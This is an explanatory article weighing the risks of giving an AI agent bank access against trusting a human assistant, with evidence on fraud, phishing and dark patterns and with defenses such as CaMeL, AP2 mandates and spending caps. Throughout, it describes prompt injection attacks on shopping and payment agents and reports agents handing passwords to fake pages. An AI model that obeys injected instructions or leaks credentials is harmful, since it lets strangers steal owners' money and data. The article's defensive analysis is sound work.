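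## How the risk compares with trusting a human assistant

People gave others access to their money long before AI agents existed. A bookkeeper knows the company's bank password, a daughter pays her father's bills, and a personal assistant books flights on the employer's card. Wang defends his agent's access partly by comparing it with his human assistant's.

### Wang's argument

Wang's assistant has his credit card details, access to his calendar, copies of his flight confirmations and a document with his family's passport numbers. She lives abroad, and he has never met her in person. He trusts her because she has earned it over time and because she could not do the job otherwise. He worries that she could misuse the card, that someone could steal her computer, or that someone could impersonate him to get information from her.

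His argument has three premises, the last of which he only implies:

1. Delegation always carries risk, because a helper with access can steal, have an accident or fall for a deception.
2. People accept this risk because the helper needs the access to be useful.
3. An agent brings different risks, but they are no worse in proportion to the help it gives.

If all three are true, someone who would trust a human assistant has little reason to refuse an agent. But Wang calls the agent's risks "completely different" from the assistant's, admits his agent's access still makes him uncomfortable, and leaves readers to decide whether the value justifies the risk.

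Two details in his post weaken the comparison. He writes that he is trading one set of risks for another, but he still seems to employ the assistant, so the agent's risks are added to hers. He also compares her limited access with the agent's almost complete access, which includes his bank login and text messages. Neither is on his list of what she has.

Replies on Hacker News mostly disputed the third premise. One commenter thought that the law gives some protection against a dishonest assistant, but doubted that a bank or insurer would side with someone whose bot had drained their account. Another wrote that an AI assistant can do far more damage in a short time than a person can, and a third wrote that an AI is much easier to phish. A fourth saw no point in building trust with a bot that works today but could pick up a malicious skill tomorrow. The commenters offered no data, but evidence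 exists on most of these points.

### Theft by trusted people

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. In administrative support, probably the department closest to a personal assistant's work, the median loss was $60,000.

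These figures don't show how likely an assistant is to steal, because ACFE has no data on employees who stole nothing. ACFE also asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on in the previous 21 months, which raises the reported losses. Its investigators estimate that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, based on professional judgment rather than measurement.

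Of the perpetrators in the report, 88% had no earlier fraud charge or conviction and 85% had never been disciplined at work for fraud, so most would have passed a background check. Those who had worked for the organization for more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year.

Long service usually brings more access and a better knowledge of the controls, so the difference doesn't mean that loyal employees become dishonest. But it suggests a limit to the trust that Wang has built up over time. Years without a problem are good evidence that an assistant is honest, but they may also lead the employer to give her more access and check less, so any theft can do more damage.

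The figures apply only loosely to an assistant who works for one person. A company has more money to steal, but also more people who might notice. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, while a personal assistant may have no coworkers. But someone who reads their own card statement could spot a strange $500 charge sooner than a company with thousands of invoices. ACFE also found that 84% of perpetrators showed at least one warning sign, most often living beyond their means, which Wang would have trouble noticing in someone he has never met.

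ACFE counts only fraud against an organization by someone who works for it. This leaves out theft by carers and by relatives who manage an older person's money. In some ways these people are more like Wang's assistant than an accountant is, because they have access to one person's money and nobody audits them. Official records probably miss many cases, because victims may depend on the person stealing from them or may not want to report a son or daughter to the police.

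Money can be stolen through an agent's access even though the agent itself has no debts and no use for the money, and so lacks the usual motive for theft. An attacker can use an agent's access by injecting instructions, or steal the credentials it stores. With a human assistant, the main potential thief is someone whose name the employer knows, whereas with an agent it is an unknown number of strangers.

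### How often people fall for phishing

The claim that an AI is easier to phish than a person would matter less if people were also easy to phish. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. About once a month in 2023, the center sent each employee a fake phishing email, and employees who clicked the link failed the test.

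In the first month, 9.7% of employees failed a phishing test. By the end, 56% had failed at least once and 25.9% at least twice. The failure rate depended heavily on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. In a conference talk on the same experiment, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff (2025) concludes that whoever chooses the phishing emails controls the failure rate.

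Employees clicked on about 12.7% of the emails sent. If every employee had the same independent chance of clicking on each of eight emails, about 66% would have clicked at least once (1 − 0.873⁸). The actual figure was ten points lower, probably because some people are consistently more careful than others. For a similar reason, the formula overestimates the chance that repeated attacks on an agent will succeed at least once.

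Training made little difference. Employees in four of the five groups saw a training page as soon as they clicked, while the fifth group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The medical center also required a yearly security course, but employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before. An earlier study of 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues discuss, found that people who received this kind of training did worse than those who received none.

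Employees who clicked might have closed the page without typing a password, and the medical center had exempted the test emails from its filters, which would have caught some real attacks. The 56% is therefore higher than the share who would have lost a password to real emails like these. But a thief who wanted one particular person's money could write a more convincing email than a template for thousands of employees.

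Attack success rates for agents, which range from 0% to 97% in published tests, usually count a completed action, such as sending data to the attacker, which is harder to achieve than a click. The attackers in those tests were also often experts who had studied the models. Comparing the 12.7% here with the 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 therefore does not show that the model is 60 times safer than a person.

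UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports the researchers' advice to rely less on training and more on two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. These can prevent a loss even after someone has clicked a phishing link. An owner who lets an agent read the two-factor codes gives up much of the protection those codes provide.

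### People and agents in the same tests

A fairer comparison gives people and agents the same task with the same misleading design in it. Researchers have done this with dark patterns, website designs that push visitors into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds express shipping. These tests show whether an assistant notices that a page is misleading, although dark patterns differ from theft because the shop usually delivers what it charges for.

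In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 700 such tasks, 600 on websites they had generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones. An attempt failed if the design had its intended effect, for example if someone who wanted only flowers also bought a vase. On the generated sites, people fell for the design in 31% of attempts and agents in 60% to 79%. On the copies of real sites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents.

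When the researchers removed the misleading elements from the generated sites, the agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result. The gap between people and agents was widest for false signs of popularity, such as dubious reviews, which misled people in 18% of attempts and agents in 60% to 94%. People did worst with hidden extras, which they fell for in 55% of attempts, compared with 50% for the best agent.

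The generated sites may have been biased against agents, because the researchers had an agent try each task and used its results to make the trap harder to avoid. They did not adjust the real sites this way, and the gap there was somewhat smaller but still large.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found that people and agents had similar weaknesses. The researchers used a browser extension to add misleading elements to 55 live websites, and most of the 29 human participants did not realize the elements had been added. Both people and agents avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided four other kinds of design, including fake signs of popularity, more than 85% of the time. Since agents in the other study usually fell for fake signs of popularity, the details of a design probably matter as much as its type.

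It is unclear whether better models help. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more vulnerable, and *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that the higher-performing agents were the most vulnerable on its four test websites. But in Cuvin and colleagues' main results, GPT-5 fell for 71% of the designs, compared with 79% for the older GPT-4o. All these tests date from 2025, and newer models could do better or worse.

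A test by 1Password is closer to handling a bank login, but it had no human comparison group. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which eight models had access to simulated email, a browser and a store of passwords. Their safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model made at least one critical error, such as giving a password to an attacker.

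In one scenario in the 1Password test, an email linked to a fake Microsoft login page. Opus 4.6 opened the page, fetched the real password, submitted it and only then warned that the address was false. Models are good at recognizing such pages when asked. Meller cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 identified 99.6% of phishing websites. But in the 1Password test, nobody had asked the model to look for threats. In another scenario, the user wanted to forward meeting notes that also contained database passwords. Every model forwarded the notes on every run without mentioning the passwords.

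The researchers then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, and the scores rose to between 95% and 99%. 1Password wrote both the advice and the test, and attackers had no chance to adapt to the advice, so the gain may not be as far ahead as it appears of the 1.7 points that the medical center gained from training its staff. 1Password also has a commercial interest, since its products control how agents get passwords. Its post gives two different totals for the drop in critical errors, from 287 to 10 and from 65 to 2.

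| Test | Result for people | Result for agents | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails at a medical center | 56% failed at least once in eight months | Not tested | Clicking a link |
| Dark patterns on generated sites | 31% | 60% to 79% | Share of attempts in which the design worked |
| Dark patterns on copies of real sites | 33% | 55% to 71% | The same |
| Dark patterns added to live sites | Three types avoided less than half the time, four more than 85% | The same pattern | Avoiding the design |
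| Workplace scenarios with passwords | Not tested | Scores of 35% to 92% without advice | Warning the user and refusing dangerous actions |

The second and third rows support the commenter who thought an AI was easier to fool, but the fourth does not. None of these tests had people and agents handle the same bank login or respond to the same impostor, so we still don't know whether a person or an agent would give away a bank password more often.

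### What the failure rates leave out

Even if an agent fell for the same share of scams as a human assistant, it could expose its owner to larger losses, partly because many more strangers can reach it. To deceive Wang's assistant, a thief has to learn that she exists and how to contact her, then pass as Wang. To reach an agent, a thief only has to send its owner an email or a text, or put text on a page the agent will visit. An agent that runs all the time is also exposed for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an assistant who works 40. It can read a malicious message at 3 a.m. and send a payment before its owner wakes up.

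Theft through an agent is also likely to be faster. In ACFE's cases, a person who stole alone took a median of $55,000 over 12 months. An agent could send an entire balance in minutes. An assistant with the bank password could do the same, but an employee who wants to keep the job and avoid suspicion has reason to steal slowly, which gives the employer time to notice the theft in bank statements. A stranger who has hijacked an agent has no such reason and would probably take as much as possible at once.

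One attack can work on many people, as the vacation email did. But no email in that experiment fooled even a third of its recipients, while the notes with hidden passwords worked on all eight models every time. A text that works on one agent may also work on thousands of others, so a criminal can profit even after spending weeks on it. Few criminals would put that much work into deceiving one person's assistant to get a credit card number.

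A human assistant who receives an odd request can phone her employer. This doesn't help if an impostor's request seems normal to her, and she might not recognize the voice of someone she has never met. An agent can also check with its owner, and Wang's does so in a private Slack workspace, where a stranger would find it hard to impersonate him. But it is difficult to get an agent to recognize when it should ask. Opus 4.6 had the information it needed to recognize the fake login page and still submitted the password first.

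Agents can also be too persistent. Wang complains that his sometimes spends a lot of time on things a person would have abandoned. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of six agents, notes that people often abandon a task when a website becomes frustrating. Giving up can protect them, because someone who finds a checkout page strangely difficult may leave before paying a fake shop.

The phishing experiment gives little support for the idea that people learn from being fooled. A quarter of the employees failed at least twice, although most employees in the experiment were in groups that saw an explanation after each failure. An agent often starts a new conversation with no record of an earlier scam unless someone has saved a note about it. Wang says his agent does not repeat a mistake once he has corrected it, but an agent can lose a correction, as Summer Yue's agent probably lost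 her order to wait. The advantage of software is that a developer can send a correction to every user, while a human assistant's experience usually protects only her employer.

### Who can be held responsible

An assistant who steals may be prosecuted, sued and fired. In ACFE's cases, victims referred 54% of frauds to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals (roughly 39% of all cases) led to a guilty plea or conviction. Victims sued in 25% of cases and won or settled 82% of those lawsuits.

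These remedies often fail to recover the money. Of the organizations in ACFE's report, 56% recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything, even though the investigator was reasonably sure who the thief was in every case. An individual would probably find it even harder to get money back. Wang's assistant lives in another country, so a criminal case might need help from the police there, and a lawsuit could cost more than the assistant had taken.

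References are also an imperfect safeguard. An assistant fired for theft may struggle to find another job, which gives her a reason to stay honest, but 6% of the perpetrators in the ACFE's data had already lost a job over fraud. Organizations also often keep fraud quiet. Among those that did not report it to the police, 35% cited fear of bad publicity.

The threat of punishment probably prevents some thefts, but ACFE's data cannot show how many, because nobody records thefts that people decided not to commit. The threat of prison or a bad reference does not deter an agent. The attacker who manipulates it can be punished only if the police can find him, and someone who plants text on a web page from abroad may leave little evidence.

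The owner could instead seek compensation from the company that provides the agent or its model. Such a company has far more money than a personal assistant, so a successful claim would be more likely to be paid. But consumer software contracts commonly limit what the company owes, and open-source licenses usually exclude liability altogether. The owner would also have to show that the loss was caused by a fault in the product rather than a stolen password or a setting the owner chose. Jason Weitzman's dispute over gift card purchases shows how hard it can be to establish the cause.

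A US bank usually doesn't have to refund a customer who shared a password, whether with a human assistant or an AI agent. But an employer can at least take legal action against a dishonest assistant, while the owner of an agent may have only an unknown attacker to pursue.

Businesses can insure themselves against theft by employees, though victims notified an insurer in only 7% of ACFE's cases. A household policy that covers theft might not cover a payment that the owner's software made. An owner who is counting on insurance should therefore get the insurer's answer in writing before giving an agent access.

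### Equal access, and where the argument holds

Careful people usually give a human assistant a card with a low limit, or a separate login if the bank offers one, as Wells Fargo does for human delegates, rather than their own bank password. Companies have similar reasons to divide up access, since the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners attributes more than half of its fraud cases to missing controls or to people who got around existing ones. A fair comparison would therefore assume that the agent and the assistant have the same access.

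Suppose that each year a human assistant has a 2% chance of misusing a card up to its $2,000 limit, and an AI agent with the bank password and two-factor codes has a 0.5% chance of losing $20,000. The expected loss is $40 a year for the assistant and $100 for the agent. If the agent had only the $2,000 card, its expected loss would be $10. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an agent that is less likely than a person to cause a loss can still be the greater risk if it has access to more money.

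The first of Wang's three premises is well supported. Trusted people steal, usually with no prior record that would have warned anyone, and more than half of a large workforce clicked on a fake email within eight months. An owner who rejects agents because they can be deceived should have similar doubts about people.

The second premise is only partly true. An assistant needs card details to buy a plane ticket, but not the password to the bank account behind the card. Wang's chores did not require a bank login either. Help and risk are harder to separate in his texts, because appointments and bank codes arrive in the same inbox. One commenter on Hacker News gives his agent only its own accounts and accepts that this makes it less useful.

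Whether the third premise holds depends on the access:

| Access | Do people often give it to an assistant? | Does the comparison support giving it to an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar and restaurant bookings | Yes | Yes, if the bookings don't require access to all the owner's texts |
| A card with a low limit | Yes | Yes, because the limit applies to both |
| The main mailbox | Sometimes | Only partly, because any stranger can write to it and it receives password resets |
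| The bank password and one-time codes | Rarely, except to a spouse, relative or bookkeeper | No |

When an agent has access only to a $100 card, it matters little if it falls for misleading websites twice as often as a person. The agent also has no motive of its own to steal. Wang's argument is sound for this kind of access, and the agent may even be the safer choice.

The comparison with a human assistant does not justify giving an agent the bank password and the two-factor codes. Wang's assistant has neither, as far as his post shows. People who do give someone full access usually choose a person they know well, who can be held to account if money disappears. Replacing a trusted relative with an agent removes the risk that the relative will steal, but lets many more strangers try to get into the account. No study has measured which of those risks is greater. The owner can judge the relative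 from years of acquaintance, but cannot know who will write to the agent next.

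## Limits that reduce the possible loss

An owner can't control who writes to the agent, but can limit the money and data the agent can reach, the payments it can make without approval, and what its software does with text from strangers. Each limit makes the agent somewhat less convenient, and several protect less than they seem to.

### Limits on the account

A read-only connection prevents the agent from moving money through that connection. The owner has to make every payment, though the agent can still find the bill and check that the account covers it. The bank has to enforce the restriction, because a connection that allows payments isn't read-only even if the owner has told the agent not to make any. IBTimes UK notes that Schwab's planned connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI programs to outside tools, and that this standard does not make a connection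 read-only by itself. Schwab has to set the permissions that prevent transactions.

Read-only access still exposes private data. A year of transactions can show where the owner works, what they earn, who their landlord is and which doctors they see. An agent that also browses the web can leak this data, or a one-time code, by including it in a web address it opens. Willison says leaking private data is the most common prompt injection risk he has seen demonstrated.

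The data can also help a thief steal money later. If the transactions show that the owner pays an electricity company about $80 on the 5th of each month, a forged bill for $83 on the 3rd will look right to the agent and probably to the owner. An owner can reduce this risk by connecting only one account, or by using an agent that can't access the web or send messages.

A separate account with a small balance limits the loss to that balance, provided the account has no overdraft or automatic top-ups and the agent's login cannot reach the owner's other accounts. In the earlier washing machine example, the agent took money from savings because one login covered both accounts. Opening the small account at a different bank prevents this, but the owner then has to move money into it, and payments fail when it runs low. An owner who adds $300 a month risks $300 at a time, but could lose $3,600 over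 a year if they never noticed the thefts.

A card with a spending cap limits the possible loss from purchases, but the type of cap matters. A cap of $200 per purchase allows ten purchases of $199 in one afternoon, while a cap of $200 in total allows only one. Some card companies also issue virtual cards, which are extra card numbers that can have their own limits or work at only one shop. A cap doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing for less than the limit, and it can block a purchase the owner wants, such as a hotel booking where the hotel puts a hold on the card for more than the price of the room.

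A list of approved payees can stop the agent from paying a forged bill into a new account, but only if the bank refuses to pay anyone else. The trusted-payee lists in EU rules don't do this, because they only determine which payments need a code. Adding a payee should require a device that the agent doesn't control. The list doesn't prevent overpayments to a listed payee, and it helps little if it includes a marketplace where anyone can sell. The owner also has to add each new plumber or dentist by hand.

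Keeping one-time codes on a device the agent can't read separates the two factors again. A thief who copies the password from the agent's files then usually can't log in, and the agent can't approve a new payee by itself. The owner should also turn off text syncing on the agent's computer and keep account recovery out of any mailbox the agent reads. The main inconvenience is that the agent can't complete a payment at night if the bank asks for a code. This limit doesn't cover payments that need no code, and it fails if the owner types in a code whenever the agent requests one.

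One broad permission can defeat a strict limit elsewhere. For example, a card capped at $200 offers little protection if the same agent also has the password to the main bank account.

### Approval by the owner

With an approval step, the agent can prepare a payment but only the owner can send it. This can catch mistakes as well as attacks, if the owner sees the payment that will actually be sent.

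For a bill, the approval screen should show the payee's name and account number, the amount, and the payment date. It should also show whether the owner has paid this account before, because the account number may be the only thing wrong with a forged bill. A question such as "Pay the electricity bill?" leaves out the details the owner needs to spot the fraud. For a purchase, the screen should list the items, the fees and the total.

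The details should come from the payment order itself, since the agent may describe it wrongly, as Operator did when it understated the cost of the eggs. The bank or payment service should also tie the approval to one payee and one amount, and ask again if either changes. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get approval for one payment and submit another.

The request also has to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't control. A hijacked agent could change the wording of a request in its own chat window, and one that can send texts could answer "yes" to a texted request. A bank app on the owner's phone avoids both problems if the agent can't operate the phone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by agents, has a similar requirement. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the screen where the owner gives consent must run on ordinary code, without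 a language model.

Even a good approval screen fails if the owner approves without reading it. Most of the evidence for this comes from other settings. For example, people approve repeated login requests to make them stop, and many employees at UC San Diego Health closed training pages within seconds. People may read more carefully when their own money is at stake, so these cases don't show how many bad payments owners would approve.

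The number of approval requests probably affects how carefully the owner checks each one. If an agent makes 20 payments a week and asks about each, the owner sees 1,040 requests a year, and a fraudulent one would be mixed in with hundreds of harmless ones. If it asks only about new payees and payments over $100, the owner might see 25 a year and have a reason to look at each. However, a $90 theft through a shop the agent has paid before would not trigger a request.

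*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested a rule of this kind for shopping agents. If the owner has not set a budget, the rule requires confirmation before the agent buys a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. It flagged all 68 purchases in which a merchant's false claims had manipulated the agent. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product when the owner had set no budget, but none of the 8 when the owner had set one. Setting a budget therefore reduces the number of confirmation requests, but a dishonest merchant could still steer the agent to the most expensive product within that budget.

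### Secrets the model never sees

An agent can use a password without the model reading it. The model sends a login request, and a separate program fills in the password, as 1Password's program does for Claude. A password that never enters the model's context can't end up in the conversation history, the model provider's logs or, as in Okta's pie shop test, a web form.

The program that holds the secrets also needs a safe way to decide which one to release. Louck and colleagues tested a sample shopping agent for AP2 that looked up a customer's payment methods by email address. When a product description contained a malicious instruction to look up another customer's payment methods too, the agent did so in 45 of 50 attempts. It received only a label for the other customer's payment method, such as the card's brand and last four digits.

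Louck and colleagues propose a fix in which the agent passes on the current session's identifier instead of choosing the customer, and the system uses it to identify the logged-in customer. The system then issues a short-lived token that works once, for one cart at one merchant. A password manager can apply a similar principle by filling in the bank's password only on the bank's own website.

Hiding a password from the agent takes the owner little work beyond setting up the program and perhaps approving each login, but it doesn't limit what the agent does after logging in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

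### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It lists three properties:

- the agent can process untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or send data out. If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft. Willison's third condition covers only sending data out, while Meta's also covers changes such as payments, so the rule applies even if the thief never learns anything private.

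An agent that reads emailed bills and pays them from the owner's bank account has all three properties. The owner could have it read bills only from known senders, though a thief who had broken into a supplier's mailbox could still reach the agent. Without access to the bank, the agent could list the bills but not pay them. The best compromise for most owners is probably to let the agent prepare payments that they then approve one by one.

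Meta describes a similar compromise for a travel assistant, which would ask before making any reservation or paying a deposit. The assistant would also open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it had composed itself, so it could not leak a one-time code by adding the code to an address.

The rule counts properties per session, and a new session starts with an empty context. Long-term memory weakens the separation between sessions. In HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, the instructions planted through a web page would have reached every later session, even one with no web access. An owner who applies the rule should treat the agent's memory and its list of regular tasks as untrustworthy if the agent could write to them while reading text from outsiders.

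Meta says the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or against excessive permissions. It also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example if the user confirms a warning without thinking.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading the bill

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to keep injected instructions from changing what an agent does, even if they fool one of its models. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

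*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a task from the AgentDojo test environment in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. CaMeL would handle such a task roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but not the bill. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and the amount, and sends the payment.
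2. The interpreter opens the file and marks its contents as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the bill and returns the account number and the amount. The interpreter stores both and marks them as untrusted too.
4. Before sending the payment, the interpreter checks a security rule that takes into account where the account number and the amount came from. It then allows or refuses the payment.

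If the bill contains a hidden instruction to change the owner's bank password, the second model may try to follow it, but the model has no tools and the program has no step that changes a password. The model can only return a wrong account number or amount.

An attacker could still steal the money by getting the model to return the wrong account, because the program would pay whatever account the model returned. A forged bill could do this without any hidden instruction. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, and Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids a payment if the payee or the amount came from untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent email private data. CaMeL can allow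 one email and block another, depending on where the contents came from.

The example rule would also block the owner's real electricity bill, because its details come from a file too. The owner could give the account number in the request and let the agent take only the amount from the bill, up to a maximum. Or the software could ask the owner to approve the payment. In both cases, the owner does some of the work they wanted the agent to do.

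The measured loss of usefulness varies widely. According to Louck and colleagues, CaMeL's separation of the two models reduces usefulness by several percentage points. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and without any attacks, it completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, including only 6 of the 16 banking tasks. These figures don't show how many tasks the model would have completed without CaMeL, and a stronger model would probably write better plans. But in another 6 banking tasks, both CaMeL and the extended version blocked the agent for breaking a security rule, even though nobody was attacking it.

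The same test shows that CaMeL does not prevent ordinary mistakes. In 22 of the 97 tasks, both versions allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. The rules check where data comes from and where it goes, but not whether the plan matches the user's request.

CaMeL's security depends heavily on its settings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.2 against attacks that insert false data instead of commands. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defense, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal setting and never with its strict one. Prompt Guard 2, a detector made by Meta, detected none of the 108 pieces of false data. Tracking data, as CaMeL does, can therefore stop attacks that a search for suspicious text misses. According to the paper, however, a complete set of rules is much harder to write for real use than for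 a test.

Another drawback is that the planning model has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that researchers had to add this information to every tool description before CaMeL could work reasonably well. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for developers. It should be feasible when the agent uses a data connection that the bank designed for programs, but harder when the agent clicks through the bank's website, where pages can change without notice. In the *ToolFence* (2026) tests, CaMeL also took significantly longer than defenses that only filter text or add warnings.

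### Signed mandates in Google's AP2

Google's AP2 puts the limits in the payment system rather than in the agent. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the owner has authorized. One mandate covers the order and another covers the payment.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the mandate for a specific payment to state the payee, the amount and the payment method. It must also contain a hash of the order, a short code calculated from the shop's signed list of items and prices. If anyone changes the order after the owner has signed, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. An execution date and an expiry time are optional.

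If the owner is present, they see the finished order and approve it. If not, they sign an open mandate in advance, which sets limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase within those limits. AP2's documentation includes an example:

1. The owner authorizes a payment of up to $200 to one shop within the next hour. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use it.
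2. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199, payable to that shop with a card ending in 4242.
3. The companies that handle the payment check the signatures, the shop, the amount and the link to the order.

An attacker who hijacked the agent during that hour could make it waste the $200 at that shop, but could not make it spend more or pay a different shop. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker.

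A mandate can also cover regular bills. An owner could allow one payment of up to $120 a month to the electricity company for a year. The agent could then pay at most $1,440, or $1,000 if the owner also set that as the total budget.

Small software errors could undo these limits. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If one program wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the limit would become $20,000.

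An agent might also use one open mandate for several purchases. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to do this unless the earlier purchase has been rejected, but a hijacked agent may not comply. The companies that handle the payment may refuse overlapping purchases, though the rules don't require them to. The $200 limit is dependable only if one of these companies tracks the purchases made under the mandate.

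### Tests of AP2 and the card companies' schemes

The signatures show that nobody changed the order after it was signed, but not that the agent chose what the owner wanted. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* on an agent they had built for an earlier version of AP2. An instruction hidden in a product description put the attacker's product at the top of the agent's list in all 10 trials. In 2 of another 10 trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data. The test was small and used a single request, for basketball shoes.

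Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on version 0.2. Besides the attack on payment methods, they used product descriptions that told the agent to change the order, such as by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 28 of 50 attempts. They then tried descriptions that gave no instructions but falsely claimed that the cheaper product was no longer available and that a more expensive one had replaced it. The agent, this time using a newer Google model, recommended the more expensive product in 66 of 90 attempts.

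These false claims worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials when the assistant read the same sentence on a web page. The web page result is more relevant to shopping agents because they normally get their information from web pages.

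The researchers also checked whether AP2's limits would have stopped orders that false claims had corrupted.

| What the false claim changed | AP2 limit | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient of the payment | List of allowed payees | All 634 |
| The price of the product | Maximum equal to the requested price | All 534 |
| The choice of product, in favor of a more expensive one | The same maximum | All 567 |
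| The items, with an extra one at the same total | The same maximum | None of 597 |

The limits work well when the owner knows the price in advance. A looser budget would have allowed the more expensive products. Catching the extra items requires a different check that compares the order with what the shop displayed. The sample agent for purchases with the owner present sets no limits, so a developer who copies it relies on the owner to notice any problem.

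*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them as high in at least one type of installation. One of these, false information that reaches the agent before anyone signs, scores 7.2 out of 10. Reusing a mandate scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents could use it at once. These scores depend partly on judgment and assume the installation has no extra protections.

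Aviv and colleagues also describe a problem with marketplaces. The owner may approve the marketplace as the payee, but a seller the owner never sees sets the price and ships the goods. A list of allowed payees does not help the owner choose between an honest seller and a dishonest one on the same site.

Visa and Mastercard have developed schemes for purchases by agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that is less useful to a thief. Visa also uses tokens for agents' payments. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent adds a record of what the owner authorized, which Louck and colleagues describe as evidence for a later dispute, not a way to prevent the purchase.

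Identifying the agent helps a shop or bank block impostors and cut off one agent without canceling the owner's card. But it doesn't show whether a product description has misled a genuine agent. None of the tests above involved the Visa or Mastercard schemes, so the results don't measure how often attacks on those schemes succeed.

### How much a cap changes the expected loss

A calculation with invented figures shows why the amount at risk matters so much. Suppose an agent reads 50 injected payment orders a year and follows each with a probability of 0.1%. There is a 50% chance that the money then leaves the account, which holds $20,000. The expected loss is

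50 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 a year

The $500 annual loss is an average. In most years the owner would lose nothing, but each year there would be about a 2.5% chance that a thief takes the whole $20,000. If the agent can reach only $200, the expected loss falls to $5 a year.

Halving the attack success rate would save $250 a year, while the cap saves $495. Without a cap, the success rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%, to save as much. An owner can set a cap in a few minutes but has no control over how quickly models improve.

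The cap also protects an owner whose estimates are wrong. If attacks really succeeded 5% of the time, the formula would give a loss of $25,000 a year, because it assumes that someone refills the account after each theft. The actual loss could reach $20,000, the full balance. A total cap of $200 would limit the loss to $200 at any success rate. A cap of $200 a month is weaker, since a thief could take $2,400 over a year if nobody noticed.

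If the cap means the owner must make two larger payments a month by hand, at five minutes each, it takes two hours a year and reduces the expected loss by $495. These figures cover only injected instructions. Stolen credentials and the agent's own mistakes would add to the loss, and the table shows which limits help against each.

| Limit | Injected instructions | Stolen credentials | The agent's own mistakes |
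|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | Stops payments, but data can still leak | A stolen token reveals data but can't move money | Stops mistaken payments |
| Separate account with a small balance | Limits the loss to the balance | The same, if the login reaches no other account | Limits the loss to the balance |
| Card with a spending cap | Limits the loss to the cap | The same for a stolen card number | Limits the loss, but not wrong purchases below the cap |
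| Approved payees only | Stops payments to a thief's account | The same, if the thief can't change the list | Stops payments to unknown payees, but not wrong amounts |
| Codes on a separate device | Stops payments that need a code, unless the owner supplies it | Usually stops a thief who has only the password | Gives the owner a chance to notice, if the bank asks for a code |
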